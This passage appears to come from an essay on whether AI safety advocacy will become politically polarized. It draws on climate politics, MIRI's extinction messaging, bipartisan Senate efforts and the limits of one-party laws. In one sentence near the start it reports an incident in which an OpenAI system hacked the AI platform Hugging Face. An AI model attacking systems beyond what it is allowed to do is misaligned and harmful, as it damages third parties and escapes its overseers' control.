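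Rivalry with China makes division more likely, because it gives opponents of a slowdown a patriotic argument. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins". Climate campaigners faced a similar argument, that American emissions cuts were pointless if China kept polluting, but falling behind in AI could also mean losing a military advantage. Some proposals are meant to satisfy both sides. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes Amodei's plan to restrict chip exports so that China slows down enough for democracies to pace their own work.

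Visible AI incidents could make political division either less or more likely. People can always say that a flood would have happened without climate change, but it is harder to deny that an AI system caused harm when its developer has a record of what it did. That makes division somewhat less likely. But *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, describes how people explained away an incident in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They said it was only a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. If leaders of one party adopt such an explanation and leaders of the other reject it, an incident could divide the public.

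### Can communicators prevent it?

Communicators don't control what presidents, companies or donors do. Gage reports that political action committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms. Some of them want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry, and scientists can't stop them by not mentioning either party.

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization* argues that some issues have stayed largely out of party politics, such as protecting the ozone layer, where the evidence was clear and industry helped to find a solution. It suggests giving both parties the same facts about AI, through annual briefings and a database of incidents that companies would report confidentially. The paper describes these ideas as tentative. Unlike the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the most advanced AI may also have no cheap substitute.

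The third premise is easier to defend if communicators only have to delay political polarization. A few years of agreement might be enough to pass the first AI safety laws, whereas climate policy needs support for decades.

### What advocates recommend

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends that AI safety campaigners avoid siding with either party. It compares a campaigner who comments on housing policy to an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid and then posts constantly about zoning, which would make people wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay accepts that regulating AI is political, so it asks campaigners to give up only the politics they don't need. Organizations would cultivate champions in both parties, take no position on other issues, and not endorse candidates, except perhaps over AI safety. Their best-known staff would not publicly support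 other causes. One commenter objected that the right cares only about industry and war, so campaigners should ally with the left.

The Public First network, which Anthropic helped to fund, tried to support champions of its cause in both parties in the midterms. Its Democratic candidates won, but most of its Republicans lost. Because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats overall, the result is weak evidence of whether the strategy persuades voters. It still left the network with fewer Republican allies in Congress.

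The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has chosen to say plainly that extinction is at stake. Its 2024 communications strategy aims to persuade major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI argues that politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. It says other groups already offer a diluted message, that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will motivate such drastic measures.

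Surveys and trials that favor messages about jobs or children don't refute this strategy, because MIRI's main audience is policymakers. The message also isn't obviously partisan. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that supporters of its leaders' book on extinction included both the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. It also said that members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking. MIRI acknowledges that it is too early to judge the book's effect.

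Newman advises building lasting organizations and relationships before a crisis. He argues that climate policy advanced because people spent decades developing proposals and earning the trust of politicians, their staff and journalists. When Congress was ready to act, they had detailed proposals to offer. *Notes from the other existential risk* similarly argues that the shock of disasters such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012 faded because no movement was strong enough to keep up the pressure.

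Other advocates want to fund shared, non-partisan audience research, modelled on the work of the British charity Climate Outreach, which offers its advice for free. A neutral body could test messages about AI, publish the results and train trusted speakers such as doctors. Its findings might be used even by professional associations and local councils that would never take advice from a campaign group. Some supporters of the idea expect only modest effects on opinion, which is realistic given the climate experiments.

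### Saying it plainly or building support first

MIRI's strategy conflicts with Newman's. Newman wants hopeful messages, small early victories and a gradual shift in the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable. MIRI wants to "shatter" that window and fears that the usual compromises would make any law useless. Newman would see a bill that only required companies to report dangerous incidents as a good start, while MIRI might see it as a way for politicians to feel they had dealt with the problem.

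They disagree partly about how much time is left. Newman wrote that the most serious risks would come in the medium and long term, which leaves time to build institutions. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a longtime campaigner on inequality and emissions, says that fighting governments and corporations together is slow at best and that there is probably no time for it. An organization that needs ten years to earn politicians' trust will be too late if dangerous systems are two years away, but if they are twenty years away, a campaign that demands an immediate shutdown may lose its credibility long before they arrive.

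Warning people before they have a way to act also carries a risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that an attack connected to fears about AI may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition that could have channeled people's fear and anger into politics. One attack can't establish that. Campaigners wouldn't have to hide what they believe to reduce this risk, because a group could warn of extinction and still give frightened people something lawful to join.

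### Bipartisan concern and a one-party law

The fourth premise seems plausible because Congress passed most of the major American environmental laws when both parties supported them, from the 1960s to the 1980s. But agreement that something is dangerous doesn't guarantee a law. Newsweek cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and Congress still struggled to agree on a bill in September 2026:

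- On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.
- On September 15, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a bill of their own.
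- On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill.

Members of both parties have since begun forming a House caucus on AI safety, but a caucus can't make rules for companies.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is harder to reconcile with the fourth premise, because it shows that one party can pass a major climate law alone. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Newman cites estimates of its climate spending ranging from hundreds of billions of dollars to a trillion or more. Democrats achieved more with narrow majorities than years of bipartisan concern had, even though climate change was already among the country's most divisive issues.

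Defenders of the premise can reply that a law passed by only one party is easier for the other to undo. In 2025, Republicans ended or shortened many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits with no Democratic votes. But companies had already built factories and solar farms by then, so the law still achieved more in three years than a bipartisan bill that never passed.

The act is also a poor model for AI safety laws. Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited mainly to taxes and spending. A law that made companies test their systems or pause development would ordinarily need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. For now, new federal AI rules therefore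 depend on Republican votes or on Trump.

Partisan pressure might change Trump's mind about AI. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, garrison (2026) argues that a politician who takes up a popular cause gains support without making the cause less popular, and notes that Trump backed down on tariffs after intense partisan criticism. But financial markets were falling when Trump paused those tariffs, so retreating promised to help them, whereas garrison expects Trump to see an AI slowdown as bad for the stock market. The climate cause was also popular in 1997, yet strong Republicans became less likely to expect future warming during Clinton's campaign on the issue.

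How much bipartisan support matters depends on the policy. A party with a narrow majority and the presidency could fund AI safety research, as Democrats did with clean energy. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would be much harder to achieve that way, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could join an international agreement without the Senate's approval, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement, but Donald Trump has since withdrawn the country from it twice.
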